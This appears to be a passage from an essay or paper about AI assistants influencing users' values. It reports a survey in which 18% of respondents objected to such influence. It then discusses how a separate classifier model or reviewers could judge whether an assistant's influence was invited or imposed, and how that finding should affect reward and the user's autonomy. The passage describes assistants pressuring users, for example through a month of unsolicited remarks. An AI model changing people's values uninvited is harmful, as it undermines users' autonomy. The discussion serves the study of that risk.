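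Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale classified the answers by the values people mentioned. One category, "Influential", covered whether the AI should stay neutral or take a position and try to influence users. Of the 1,500 respondents, 265 (18%) opposed such influence, 12 wanted it and 5 gave mixed or unclear answers. Influence drew more objections than any other trait, followed by behaving like a human, which 5% opposed.

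The question didn't mention influence, yet nearly one person in five raised it. But the category combines two complaints. Some respondents wanted the AI to leave decisions to them, while others wanted it to be free of political, commercial or cultural bias. Someone who wants neutral answers about an election might be delighted to have an AI coach her into liking exercise. The answers averaged 40 words and reflected whatever came to mind, so the fact that the other 82% didn't mention influence doesn't show that they would accept it. A second person independently classified a tenth of the answers, and the two sets of classifications agreed only moderately.

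Some respondents also made their instructions conditional, for example by ruling out aggressive language unless a user expressly requested it. Those conditions concern how an AI should behave, not how it may change people's values, but like the distinction between invited and imposed influence, they depend on whether the person asked. The survey modestly supports a default that an assistant doesn't try to change people's values unless they ask, with an exception for important warnings.

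### Who decides what was invited

Someone still has to decide whether an influence was invited or imposed. It shouldn't be the agent, just as the agent shouldn't decide whether the trigger in a self-binding agreement has been met. Alice knows best what she asked for, but she may not know that a month of remarks led her to ask. A developer could train a separate model to classify each change from the record of her conversations, or employ independent reviewers to do it.

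A record can show whether Alice asked for lessons, how often the assistant raised the subject first, and what happened when she told it to stop. But reasonable people will disagree about whether a month of remarks was too much pressure. Even if the model read every record perfectly, someone would have to give it a standard for judging that, and that standard would determine whose changes counted.

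The classifier needs authorisation too, because the override objection applies to it as much as to the judge. If Elsa insists that she invited everything the cult did and the classifier labels some of it as imposed, that label overrides her account of her own history and, through that, her view of jazz. Her approval of the classifier wouldn't fully solve this, because the cult may also have influenced whether she would give it. For Alice, the developer can get approval before the assistant can influence her, and ask her to renew it after a period without the assistant. The approval should meet conditions like those for Nadia's directive.

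How much authorisation the classifier needs depends on how its findings are used. If the developer only withholds reward for a change that the classifier finds the assistant imposed, nobody has overruled Alice, just as nobody overruled her when the developer gave little weight to her thumbs up. If the assistant also refuses her requests because of the finding, or follows the preferences she had a year ago, the finding determines how she may live. She should then be able to see the reasons for it and challenge them before someone other than the developer. As long as she is competent to decide, she should have the final say over how she spends her evenings.
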